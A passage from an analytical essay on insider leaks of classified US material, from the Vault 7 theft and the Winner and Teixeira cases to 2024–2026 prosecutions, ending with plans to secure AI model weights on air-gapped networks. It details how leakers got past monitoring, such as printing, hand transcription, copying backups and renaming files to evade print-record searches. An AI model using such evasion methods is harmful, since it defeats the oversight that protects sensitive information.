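Anderson may therefore have been right in a narrow sense, since he added that he was certain nobody was trying to do what Snowden did. But the controls were supposed to stop material from leaving, whatever the person meant to do with it. Martin's case is a test of slow removal. Over twenty years, a person can build up a huge collection without taking a conspicuous amount on any one day, and an alarm set to catch unusual volumes would have little to detect. The charges cover the period up to his arrest, but that may only be because he still had the material, so we can't tell from them how much he took after Secure the Net began. The FBI became interested in him because of cryptic Twitter messages that it linked to his account, and there is no public sign that an NSA alarm led to him.

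### The CIA's separate network

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence built hacking tools on DevLAN, a network separate from the agency's main computer system. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools and began to publish documents about them under the name Vault 7. That October the CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history.

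The task force concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The task force could not be more precise because DevLAN had neither user activity monitoring nor a robust audit of its servers. The CIA did not discover the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later, and the task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not know.

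DevLAN's daily security was poor in other ways. Users shared administrator-level passwords, so even good logs might have identified only the account, not the person using it. The network had no effective controls on removable media. Most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, so access to each was not limited to the people working on it, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The task force blamed a culture that put building weapons ahead of securing them.

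The task force also wrote that DevLAN had met every CIA requirement at the time, which I find the most troubling line in the report. The White House's 2012 minimum standards required agencies to monitor users on all classified networks, and the House committee had set a deadline of October 2014 for fully implementing them on Top Secret networks, including the CIA's. The CIA had applied its best monitoring to its main system but was slow to extend it to "mission systems" like DevLAN, which individual units ran. The task force attributed the delay to resources and cultural resistance. Reviews of privileged users had the same gap because they concentrated on people with special access to the main system.

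Some of DevLAN's contents seem not to have been stolen. Final versions of the tools and their source code were in a folder called Gold. The task force believed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because WikiLeaks had published older material when Gold held newer, more usable versions. That argument is only suggestive, since WikiLeaks could have been withholding the newer versions. The task force also cited the folder's stronger protection and its size of several terabytes, which made it harder to export. Large size can therefore help a defender, at least when the thief has limited time or storage.

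Prosecutors charged Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who had worked on DevLAN. According to the trial evidence summarized in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, he put outside CDs and thumb drives into his workstation and copied a backup file that was several months old. Someone who can copy a backup doesn't need to collect the files one by one and may never touch the live system that people are monitoring. According to the same summary, the CIA later became more certain how much he had taken. Schulte denied the theft. His first trial, in early 2020, ended without a verdict on the main charges, but a second jury convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, a term that also covered separate crimes involving child sexual abuse images.

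The task force's report became public because lawyers used it as evidence in the first trial. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes how he got a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department and, in 2020, asked the Director of National Intelligence what he was doing about such failures. According to a summary by the House Intelligence Committee, the CIA's own inspector general had already found in August 2016 that neither ordinary nor privileged users of the agency's main and mission systems needed a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, to log in.

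### Reality Winner's printout

Reality Winner, an Air Force veteran working for a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, took a single document. On 9 May 2017 she printed a Top Secret report on Russian military hackers' attempts to get into American election systems, which she later mailed to The Intercept. She later admitted that she had no need to know what was in it.

Limits on discs and drives could not have stopped Winner, who took the report out on paper, and an alarm for bulk copying would not have detected her. Print records identified her within days. The Intercept showed a copy to the government at the end of May to check that it was genuine, and creases on the pages suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The NSA's records showed that six people had printed it. Investigators examined those six people's work computers and found that only Winner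 had been in e-mail contact with The Intercept, on an unrelated matter. The FBI arrested her on 3 June, two days before the story appeared. In 2018 she was sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

The search was easy because few people print a report, even though thousands may read it on a screen, and Winner had printed this one only weeks earlier. The print records didn't stop her from taking the pages out of the building; she told the FBI that she had folded them and hidden them in her tights. Such records could still deter someone who knows about them and cares about getting caught, if the site keeps them. Otis, the Air National Guard base in Massachusetts where Jack Teixeira worked, lacked controls on printing.

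## 2022–2023: Teixeira carries JWICS reports out on paper

From early 2022, Jack Teixeira copied out passages from JWICS, the Top Secret network, and typed them into Discord for a group of online acquaintances. About a year later he began taking whole documents home on paper and posting photographs of them. He used no disc, drive or memory card to take the intelligence out of the secure facility. He was 21 when the FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023.

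Most of what the public knows about Teixeira's base comes from the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). The Secretary of the Air Force ordered the investigation to find out whether Teixeira's unit had followed the security rules. The inspectors reported in August 2023, seven months before he pleaded guilty, so they described his conduct as alleged and focused on the people around him.

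### A maintenance account that opened intelligence

Teixeira enlisted in the Air National Guard in September 2019 and received his Top Secret clearance in June 2021. That October he started a full-time federal tour with the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base, on Cape Cod. His main job, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, was to maintain and troubleshoot other people's classified workstations. This required access to JWICS, which also let him read the intelligence on it. He was posting some of it on Discord within about four months.

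Teixeira searched JWICS and read the results. Nothing in the public account suggests that he did anything as elaborate as Snowden, who had used an administrator's privileges to get into colleagues' personal drives.

Teixeira had the clearance and the account to open the JWICS reports, but no need to know what was in them. The Air Force Inspector General pointed out that IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it but do not need the intelligence stored there. A technician can fix a workstation without reading the files on it.

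But some people at Otis believed that anyone with the right clearance and an account was allowed to look at whatever they could find on JWICS, so they saw little reason to check whether a colleague needed a particular report.

The written rules made that mistake easier. Under Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, need to know is decided by someone who already holds the information. But on JWICS, readers could open a report without asking anyone. A few security standards, including those for the most tightly held material, also forbid people to acquire information that isn't essential to their work, but they rely on readers to apply that rule to themselves.

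Software could have enforced some of the need-to-know rule for the staff. The Inspector General listed confused staff and unclear guidance among the contributing factors, but not the design of JWICS. Access limits should work much better on a technician, who needs to read almost no intelligence reports, than on the analysts Takai and Ferguson had worried about in 2011. If JWICS sites had checked each user's job before opening a report, Teixeira's account would have been of little use to him, whatever his colleagues believed.

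His squadron also encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings, in an effort called "know your why", so that they would understand the mission and why the classified networks had to keep running. The Inspector General judged this improper because it gave the specialists more highly classified information than they needed to understand the mission. The briefings also made colleagues less sure when to object, because someone who saw an IT worker reading a report on Ukraine could reasonably have wondered whether he was following up on that week's briefing.

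### From notes to photographs

Official accounts differ slightly on when the leak began. The U.S. Department of Justice puts it in or around January 2022, while the Inspector General reported an FBI assessment that it began as early as February. Teixeira's lawyers wrote that he had made a terrible decision and repeated it "over 14 months", according to iNFOnews' *Prosecutors seek a 17-year prison term for Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira*. That fits a February start better, if he continued until shortly before his arrest. Prosecutors said he had violated his oath "almost every day, for over a year", the Sun Journal reported.

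At first Teixeira copied material by hand inside the facility, then typed it into Discord as text. This is slow but hard to detect, because the network can record only that someone opened a page, and a guard is unlikely to find a folded note.

Around January 2023, Teixeira began posting photographs of documents with their Top Secret markings showing. He reportedly said he was worried about being caught transcribing in the work centre, so he took the documents home and photographed them there. A colleague had already caught him with a handwritten note in September 2022, and the unit had told him to stop taking notes. That warning may have led him to print documents instead.

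The Justice Department describes the material as "hundreds of pages" of classified information and says Teixeira posted images of hundreds of documents. No more exact figures have been published, but these are far smaller than those in the earlier cases. Manning copied about 740,000 records, and the intelligence agencies estimate that Snowden removed 1.5 million documents. Manning's records would have filled nearly 1,500 reams of paper at one page each, so a leak of that size requires digital storage. Teixeira needed only a printer and a way to carry out a few sheets at a time, so the limits on discs and drives that the government had been adding since 2010 did not hinder him.

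The number of documents leaked is not a reliable measure of the harm. Manning's war reports were short field entries from a Secret network, and many were years old. Teixeira posted Top Secret material from sensitive sources, including descriptions of troop movements in Ukraine during the war. Joshua Levy, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, called the damage "exceptionally grave and long-lasting". The Justice Department's announcement of the sentence gives no example of a lost source or a death, so outsiders have little evidence for testing that claim.

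### The night shift and the printer

Teixeira worked nights on a crew of three, whose main duties were to make sure the heating and air conditioning worked and to answer the phones. When the wing had no intelligence missions at night, those three were the only people in the building. It was approved for open storage, which means staff may leave classified material out instead of locking it in safes, because the building itself serves as the safe.

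Having three people there offered limited protection, because inspections and other maintenance tasks sometimes took crew members to different parts of the building, where they worked alone for hours. This fell well short of two-person control, since one of them could be at a printer while the other two were elsewhere.

Otis had no permission controls to monitor print jobs and no rules about what people could print, even though print records had identified Reality Winner within days in 2017. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that anyone on the night shift could "print a high volume of products without supervision or detection".

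Security was also lax during the day. Members of the wing told inspectors that they trusted co-workers without checking their access or need to know. People followed one another through secure doors without using their own credentials, left classified terminals unlocked and did not always wear badges on the operations floor. Teixeira had valid access to the building and the network, so he did not get the documents through these lapses. They do suggest that a colleague who saw him carrying papers might not have asked about them.

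### Four warnings

Colleagues noticed what Teixeira was reading long before the FBI did. In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites and told his supervisor, but nobody made a written record.

On 15 September a member of the unit saw Teixeira looking at intelligence again and writing on a Post-it note. Someone confronted him and told him to shred it, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he destroyed it. His supervisor and another member described the incident in a memorandum for record, an informal note for the unit's own files. The unit ordered him to take no more notes on intelligence and to stop any research that his duties did not require. The order left him to decide what he needed to know, and some people in the unit thought that having an account was enough to establish a need to know.

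Less than six weeks later, on 25 October, he attended an intelligence briefing, where he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer some himself, using what appeared to be Top Secret information. When leaders in the room asked about its classification, he said it was classified but also available from open sources, a claim the inspectors' account treats as untrue. Someone told his supervisor, and the unit wrote a second memorandum. He received another order to stop his "deep dives" but kept his access to JWICS.

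On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw Teixeira viewing intelligence again. This led to a third memorandum, and more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four incidents. Until then, nobody had reported any of them to the proper security official. After internal discussion, the squadron gave security officials what the Inspector General called a "substantially minimized version" of its concerns. The officials did not receive the memoranda or an accurate description, and they opened no inquiry.

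By mid-September Teixeira had been posting for about seven months, roughly half the total period, so no report from his unit could have prevented the leak altogether. But the first three incidents came before he started posting photographs, and any of them could have led security officials to restrict his access to the systems or the building. The Inspector General estimated that a full report would have shortened the disclosures by several months. A report in September or October might have kept him from posting any photographs.

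The Air Force found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was leaking (Stars and Stripes, 2023). They had seen a young IT worker read and take notes on material unrelated to his job, and he might only have been curious. But supervisors have a duty to report suspicious behaviour because they can't tell whether it is harmless. Security officials can look into a person's searches and background, which a night-shift supervisor usually can't.

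### Why three people kept quiet

The Air Force Inspector General found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty to report what they knew and intentionally failed to do so, fearing that security officials might "overreact". Overreacting presumably meant suspending his access, which is roughly what the Inspector General thought a proper report should have led to.

In 2011, Ferguson had described a similar reluctance among Manning's supervisors, at a time when the Defense Department was rewriting its training to address such failures. In 2023 inspectors gathered views from 199 members of the 102nd Intelligence Wing, and 80 percent of them considered their security training ineffective. Many asked for practical exercises and wanted the training moved out of the annual training day, where it competed with many other compulsory subjects.

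Confusing rules probably contributed to the silence. Defense Department and Air Force instructions were inconsistent about who should be told of a security incident, and some members wrongly believed that telling a supervisor was enough. This may be why the colleagues who spotted Teixeira went no further. The three supervisors knew what the rules required of them, so the confusion does little to excuse their silence.

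Formal discipline was also inconvenient because Teixeira and many others at the wing, though members of a state's National Guard, were on federal duty, known as Title 10 status. Before disciplining them, a commander in Massachusetts had to coordinate with the 201st Mission Support Squadron at Joint Base Andrews, in Maryland, which some witnesses said caused delays. A supervisor could avoid this process by giving a verbal warning or writing a memorandum, and several Airmen had collected memoranda without proper attention from commanders or security staff. The memoranda on Teixeira were accurate enough to be useful but were not shared outside the squadron.

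The Air Force already had an office that could have used them. Its Counter-Insider Threat Hub combines monitoring data with commanders' reports and personnel, medical and law-enforcement records, much as the White House had envisaged in its 2012 standards. A wing's information protection office is supposed to pass concerns to its counterpart at the major command, the next level up, which files a report with the hub. The process failed at its first step because the supervisors never gave the wing's security staff a full account.

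### What the background check had found

Investigators had found "some negative information" about Teixeira before he received his clearance. The summary of the Inspector General's report gives no details, but the information was probably about events that prosecutors described in 2023 when they argued for keeping him in custody. His high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails, guns and racial threats, and the local police had then refused him a firearms permit.

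The officials who decide on clearances weigh a person's whole record, and they approved Teixeira. They notified his wing of the decision but not of the negative information, because the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out the checks, does not routinely share such details with a member's unit. The Air Force Inspector General saw indications that Teixeira could have been subject to enhanced monitoring, and thought the unit might have acted faster on later warnings if it had known about his past.

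The NSA had missed the CIA's concerns about Snowden in a similar way, but the missing information probably mattered less at Otis. The supervisors had their own evidence of four incidents and still held back, so knowing about a school suspension might not have changed their minds. There is also a case for keeping such details from units, since a commander might hold a recruit's teenage behaviour against him after the adjudicators had decided that it did not disqualify him. Telling the unit only that someone needed closer monitoring would avoid much of that problem.

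### How the leak came out

Teixeira's audience exposed him by passing the material on. The documents moved from a closed Discord server to Twitter and other networks, then spread widely, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) reported that they eventually reached pro-Russian military bloggers. His typed paragraphs had circulated for most of a year with no public sign that the government had noticed. Photographs of marked documents were much more credible to strangers, which is probably why they spread so far.

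The first news reports appeared on 6 April 2023, and the FBI arrested Teixeira a week later. The FBI's affidavit supporting the charges cites Discord records connecting the account to him and logs from two government agencies. One agency's logs showed that he had opened a leaked document in February, about a day before another user reposted its contents. The other agency's logs showed that he had searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on 6 April, apparently to learn what investigators knew.

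So at least some of his activity on the classified networks was recorded, as Manning's had been, but nothing in the public account shows that those records raised an alarm before the story broke. Suspicious activity should have been easier to spot in them than in the NSA's records of Snowden, whose job involved moving huge numbers of files. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Teixeira made hundreds of searches for classified documents unrelated to his duties. That is several a week, by someone whose job was to keep the workstations running. Software that compared people's searches with their jobs would have had a good chance of picking him out, although he could have cited the weekly briefings in his defence.

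Shortly before his arrest, Teixeira destroyed and threw away his electronic devices, deleted his online accounts and urged his online acquaintances to do the same.

### Discipline, prison and a court-martial

On 11 December 2023 the Air Force announced that it had disciplined 15 people, the same number as after Manning's leak. According to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023), the penalties ranged from removal from a post to non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a court-martial. Those punished included sergeants and colonels.

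Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led its intelligence group, received administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policy (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*). The Inspector General had found that the wing's information-security programme lacked meaningful activity before 2023. Inspection data going back to 2020 had also shown problems that the wing's leaders should have noticed. Riley had told his staff in June that corrections were under way.

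The Air Force also took the intelligence group off its mission after identifying Teixeira as the source. Eight months later, other units were still doing the group's work, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

In March 2024 Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. Prosecutors asked for 16½ years in prison, The Boston Globe reported, and his lawyers proposed 11. His lawyers said he had only wanted to educate his friends about world events and never meant to harm the United States, according to Good Morning America's *Lawyers for Jack Teixeira argue for reduced sentence*. Attorney General Merrick Garland said Teixeira had been trying to impress anonymous friends on the internet. Both accounts could be true, and neither suggests he was working for a foreign government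 or trying to expose wrongdoing.

On 12 November 2024 Teixeira apologized in court for the harm he had caused, and Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. The Air Force tried him separately at a court-martial in March 2025, where he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by disposing of his devices and telling others to delete his messages. The military judge gave him a dishonourable discharge and no further prison time.

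## 2023–2026: Controls and cases since Teixeira

On 14 April 2023, the day after the FBI arrested Teixeira, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day review of how his department protected classified information. In a memo three days later, the Department of Defense (2023) told all its components to start checking their own practices without waiting for the result. On 30 June, Austin signed a set of orders based on the review. The department did not release the review itself, Federal News Network reported, so outsiders know its findings only from officials' summaries.

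The reviewers found that the overwhelming majority of cleared staff followed the rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Austin approves changes to classified information handling following leaks*. That is probably true, but not very reassuring when one person can do so much damage. It is more useful to know that sites far from headquarters were unsure about some of the rules, including when to report a security violation up the chain of command, as an official said in PBS's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak*. Otis had that problem, and Manning's base in Iraq probably did too.

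### The orders of 2023

Limits on printing were among the earliest changes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Limited printing and more education top changes following Pentagon leaks* (2023). Austin's June orders went further:

- units had to appoint Top Secret control officers to keep account of their most sensitive material;
- secure rooms needed equipment to detect phones and other electronic devices;
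- the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks, had to find faster ways to warn local commanders about their staff;
- a new Joint Management Office for Insider Threat and Cyber Capabilities would help to widen user activity monitoring.

Some of these orders fit Teixeira's case better than others. A control officer can count the documents on a register, but someone who prints a report from JWICS makes a new copy that the officer won't know about unless the printing system records it. Device detectors help against a phone camera inside the room, but Teixeira took his photographs at home. Wider monitoring looks much more promising, because he ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his work.

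Within 30 days of the leak, the Air Force held a security stand-down in which its members reviewed procedures and took extra training. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* also lists new measures, including stricter enforcement of need to know for paper and electronic files, clearer duties to report worrying behaviour, and a formal hand-off of security records when people change posts. The Air Force did not explain how it would enforce need to know on a computer. It probably can't do so by itself on JWICS, where its members can open reports from many other agencies.

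### How much the department carried out

There seems to be no public inspection of Austin's orders comparable to the 2016 check on the NSA's repairs, so the evidence on what happened to Austin's orders is indirect.

*The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), a Department of Defense instruction that took effect on 20 December 2024, requires each component to run a hub that combines monitoring data with other records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must assess the components' insider-threat programmes and run a department-wide hotline. The instruction also calls for a policy that lets insider-threat staff see disciplinary files and suspensions, although the White House had already required access to disciplinary files in 2012.

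The instruction's list of officials with duties under the programme does not include the joint office. Instead, the under secretary for intelligence and the chief information officer share oversight of monitoring. The department may have dropped the office, renamed it or left it off the list. The department already had an insider-threat analysis centre, which it had created in 2014, as ClearanceJobs pointed out.

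The same 2024 instruction replaced a memo of 29 August 2023 about a "stand-down" of user activity monitoring on the unclassified network. The department apparently suspended one of its monitoring programmes two months after Austin asked for more monitoring. The memo's title gives no reason. The 2024 instruction makes the chief information officer responsible for monitoring standards on both classified and unclassified networks. Activity on the unclassified network can matter to a classified one, as it did with Manning's copy of wget.

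The Navy's goals for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 still included integrating its monitoring and analysis tools on the classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS, according to a summary in HigherGov's *Insider Threat*. This may mean upgrading tools the Navy already had. If it means installing them for the first time, the work was more than ten years behind the White House's standards.

Auditors have also found weaknesses in related areas. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of DoD OIG-Issued Reports Related to Protecting Classified Information* (2023) counted 690 recommendations from 2013 to 2023, but the report is classified, so the public can't tell how many the department has acted on. In an audit announced in December 2024, the Inspector General found that DoD components did not keep complete or accurate inventories of their classified mobile devices.

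DCSA documented more than 800 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at contractors' sites in fiscal year 2025, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. A violation does not necessarily involve a leak, and GAO was examining DCSA's oversight of contractors, not Austin's orders. But DCSA oversees an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, so these weaknesses could affect a great deal of classified work.

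### Asif Rahman's printouts

Prosecutions since 2023 are another test of the controls. On 17 October 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst since 2016, printed two Top Secret documents. He took them out, photographed them and sent them to people not authorized to have them, Northern Virginia Magazine reported, citing a Justice Department release. The documents described Israel's preparations to strike Iran and appeared on social media that month.

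The FBI arrested Rahman in Cambodia in November, at most about six weeks after the printing. According to Harici's *Former CIA analyst sentenced to three years for leaking Israel's military plans*, investigators traced the download to his post at the US embassy in Phnom Penh. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months that June (AFP's *37 months in prison for ex-CIA analyst who leaked docs* (2025)).

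Investigators worked quickly, but they knew from the publication which two documents to look for. Rahman also admitted that he had downloaded, printed and distributed classified material on several other occasions, according to NDTV's *Ex-CIA Analyst Jailed For Over 3 Years For Leaking Classified Information*. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison* quotes an official saying that he had betrayed the country "for months". If his earlier activity triggered any alarms, they did not stop him from printing the Israeli documents.

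### Nathan Laatsch, inside the insider-threat division

Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, was what ClearanceJobs called a "watcher". In March 2025 he offered classified information to a friendly foreign government by e-mail. The Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* says that the FBI opened its operation after a tip about the offer and that an undercover agent posed as a foreign official.

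Prosecutors said at the time that Laatsch transcribed material at his desk and delivered it on a thumb drive, according to SC Media's *DIA IT specialist charged in espionage attempt*. He seems to have used the drive only for delivery. He had to get his transcription past the agency's controls, and limits on removable media don't prevent transcription.

The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025 after he left material at an agreed spot, and he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. He admitted copying intelligence at work and giving it to the agent, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*.

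He was arrested less than three months after the offer, but he had effectively brought himself to the FBI's attention. The FBI was already investigating when he did the copying he was charged with, so we can't tell from this case whether his agency would have noticed it without help. The case does show that a monitoring team needs someone outside it to check on its members.

### Charges from 2024 to 2026

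The following accounts come from prosecutors' allegations when they brought the charges.

Gokhan Gun, an electrical engineer working for the Defense Department, allegedly printed more than 250 documents between May and 7 August 2024. According to Beckford's *Defense Department contractor arrested and charged with mishandling classified documents* (2024), investigators watched him leave work with rolled papers in a translucent shopping bag. They arrested him on 9 August and found a Top Secret document in his backpack. Beckford says he planned to fly to Mexico on 8 August, but Fox 5 DC's *DoD employee charged after trying to leave US with top secret documents* (2024) puts the flight on the day of the arrest.

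Ewa Ciszak, an employee of the Missile Defense Agency, allegedly began taking papers home around February 2025. Agents searched her home, car and backpack on 18 June and found documents she had taken from work that day (Justice Department, *Department of Defense Employee Charged with Unlawful Retention of Classified Documents*).

Ashley Tellis, a State Department adviser who also worked for the Defense Department, allegedly had more than 1,000 pages of classified documents at home when the FBI arrested him in October 2025. The Justice Department's *Government Employee Arrested for Unlawful Retention of National Defense Information* describes him renaming a classified file, printing part of it under the new name and deleting the renamed copy. A search of the print records for the original title would presumably have missed that printout, so print records also need to include each file's contents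 or origin.

Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer for a contractor, allegedly printed or copied reports in a SCIF and gave the information to a reporter. The reporter contributed to at least five articles containing the information (Justice Department, *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*). The FBI says his access began on 28 October 2025, and agents found a Secret document in a lunchbox in his car on 8 January 2026, according to WMAR's *Maryland U.S. Navy Vet turned contractor accused of stealing secret national defense* (2026).

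Ian Brinksman, a systems-integration developer at a contractor, allegedly passed secrets to a romantic partner who published a newsletter. The FBI says at least five of the newsletter's 2026 articles matched classified reports, and its affidavit cites database logs, badge records and phone records (Khaleej Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026)). The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026 after a CIA referral, according to The AZB's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested Over Alleged Leak of National Defense Information* (2026).

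A Justice Department official said in a statement that Brinksman had "reached far outside his own duties" for the material (Townhall, *FBI Arrests Government Contractor Over Alleged Leaks of Classified Defense Information*, 2026). If the charges against him and Perez-Lugones are true, people with technical jobs could still open intelligence they had no need to read, as Teixeira could. That would not prove that Austin's orders had failed, because both men worked on contracts for intelligence agencies, and Austin had no authority over the CIA. The cases of Gun, Ciszak and Laatsch test the Defense Department's measures more directly.

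| Person and status | Start of known conduct | Arrest or search | Interval | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, convicted | 17 October 2024 for the Israeli documents; earlier for others | November 2024 | Up to six weeks for those documents | Probably publication |
| Laatsch, pleaded guilty | March 2025 | 29 May 2025 | Two to three months | Tip about his e-mail |
| Gun, charged | May 2024 | 9 August 2024 | About three months | Unclear |
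| Ciszak, charged | February 2025 | 18 June 2025 | About four months | Unclear |
| Perez-Lugones, indicted | 28 October 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Ten weeks | Unclear |
| Brinksman, charged | 2026 | 23 October 2026 | Under ten months | CIA referral |

### Does monitoring now catch people sooner?

The intervals are shorter than Teixeira's 14 months and far shorter than Harold Martin's twenty years, but the quickest arrest came six years before Austin's review. The FBI arrested Reality Winner in 2017, 25 days after she printed the report she leaked. Manning was arrested less than five months after she carried out her first disc.

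The best evidence that monitoring has improved comes from the cases of Gun, Ciszak and Tellis. Investigators apparently suspected them while the papers were still in their homes, and the announcements mention no publication that could have exposed them. An alert about unusual printing would explain this well, particularly for Gun, since investigators could count his printouts. A colleague's report would also explain it. Prosecutors don't have to reveal how a case began, and they have good reason not to, since doing so could help future leakers avoid detection.

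The other cases fit the older pattern better. Laatsch's own e-mail exposed him. Rahman's documents were on social media before investigators traced them. By the time of Brinksman's arrest, the newsletter had been publishing classified material for months, and its publisher had advertised this in a fundraising article. The CIA may have spotted him in its database logs, but the newsletter's articles had given it good reason to check them.

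The cases are good evidence that access and print records can quickly identify a suspect once investigators know which documents to look for. They are weaker evidence that monitoring these records now alerts investigators without such a lead. At least one of the three most promising cases probably began with an automated alert, but the public can't tell which.

### The cases nobody sees

A list of prosecutions leaves out anyone whom a control stopped or deterred. If a would-be leaker gives up because a drive is blocked, there is no arrest. An agency may also deal with a suspicious employee by quietly removing their access. The department's controls could therefore be working better than they appear to be from the court cases.

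The list also leaves out undetected thefts, which could make the controls look better than they are. The DevLAN theft might still be undetected if WikiLeaks had not announced it. Someone who sells documents to one discreet buyer is much harder to find than someone who gives them to a newsletter, so publicity-seekers are probably over-represented among the people caught.

Recent cases also make detection look faster than it is, because they include only leakers who have already been caught. Anyone who began leaking in October 2025 and was arrested by October 2026 was caught within a year, but people who started at the same time and take longer to catch aren't on the list yet. Someone who began in 2023 and lasted as long as Martin would be arrested in 2043. A fair comparison would measure what share of the people who began leaking in a given year were caught within twelve months, but nobody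 knows how many people began.

The same gap makes it hard to judge whether the limits on discs and drives work. Most of these cases involve printed or handwritten material, and none of the published accounts describes anyone copying a large database onto a drive at work. The limits may have stopped bulk theft, or people who want a few reports may find paper easier. Someone may also have copied a database without anyone noticing.

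## 2024–2026: Plans for air-gapped AI training and what an insider there could take

Since 2024, security researchers and at least one leading AI company have been working out how to train AI models on networks as isolated as the government's classified ones. They mainly want to protect the model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission and strip out its safeguards.

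The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, reports no confirmed public cases of AI model weights being stolen as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, since the DevLAN theft went unnoticed for about a year.

### RAND's five security levels

Most current plans build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and sets out five security levels, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that Security Level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateurs, SL3 to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 to protect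 a developer that a state has made a priority target. The speaker added that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

The 2024 report also gave companies advice they could follow immediately. According to a RAND newsletter, this included letting fewer people access the weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. The NSA tried to cut its number of privileged users after Snowden, but the number kept rising.

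SL3 is too low for an insider such as an administrator working for a foreign intelligence service, who would give a valid account inside the building to the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop. It makes sense for an engineer who copies some files before changing jobs. Even Nevo, RAND's lead author, does not treat the air gap as sufficient, since *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists "digital access to air-gapped networks" among attack routes.

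*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserted that no company met even SL3 in July 2025. Outsiders can't easily check this, because some developers have made no public commitments on security.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed plan for an isolated site is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit project that aims to make it possible for AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists insider security among the project's aims. The draft's contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though being acknowledged in it doesn't imply that they endorse all of it.

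The proposed network would have no connection to outside networks, but it could link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Like SIPRNet, it would be isolated but used from many buildings. The weights would stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each confined to one facility. Enclaves would run only tested and cryptographically signed code, and nobody could write code interactively inside one. A physical limit would keep each enclave's outgoing connection too slow for stealing weights, even if the other defences failed.

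Someone will still need to move large files between enclaves. The Army kept its disc burners in Iraq for a similar reason. Thiergart and colleagues would send anything above the bandwidth limit on encrypted physical media, so carrying a drive out of an enclave would be a normal part of somebody's job. Encryption makes this much safer than Manning's unmarked discs, because a courier who steals a drive also needs the key. The greater risk is a person who can get both the drive and the key, or two people who cooperate.

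The draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for the higher tiers. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort. The group describes its vetting as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, and it lists whether this is enough as an open question.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues for extending security clearances, or something like them, to AI companies, partly so that they can divide up sensitive work and see classified intelligence about threats. It warns that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. Government vetting might well help catch applicants with false identities or undisclosed foreign ties. But Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all had clearances, so relying on vetting instead of limits on access would be a mistake.

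### Government drafts and other proposals

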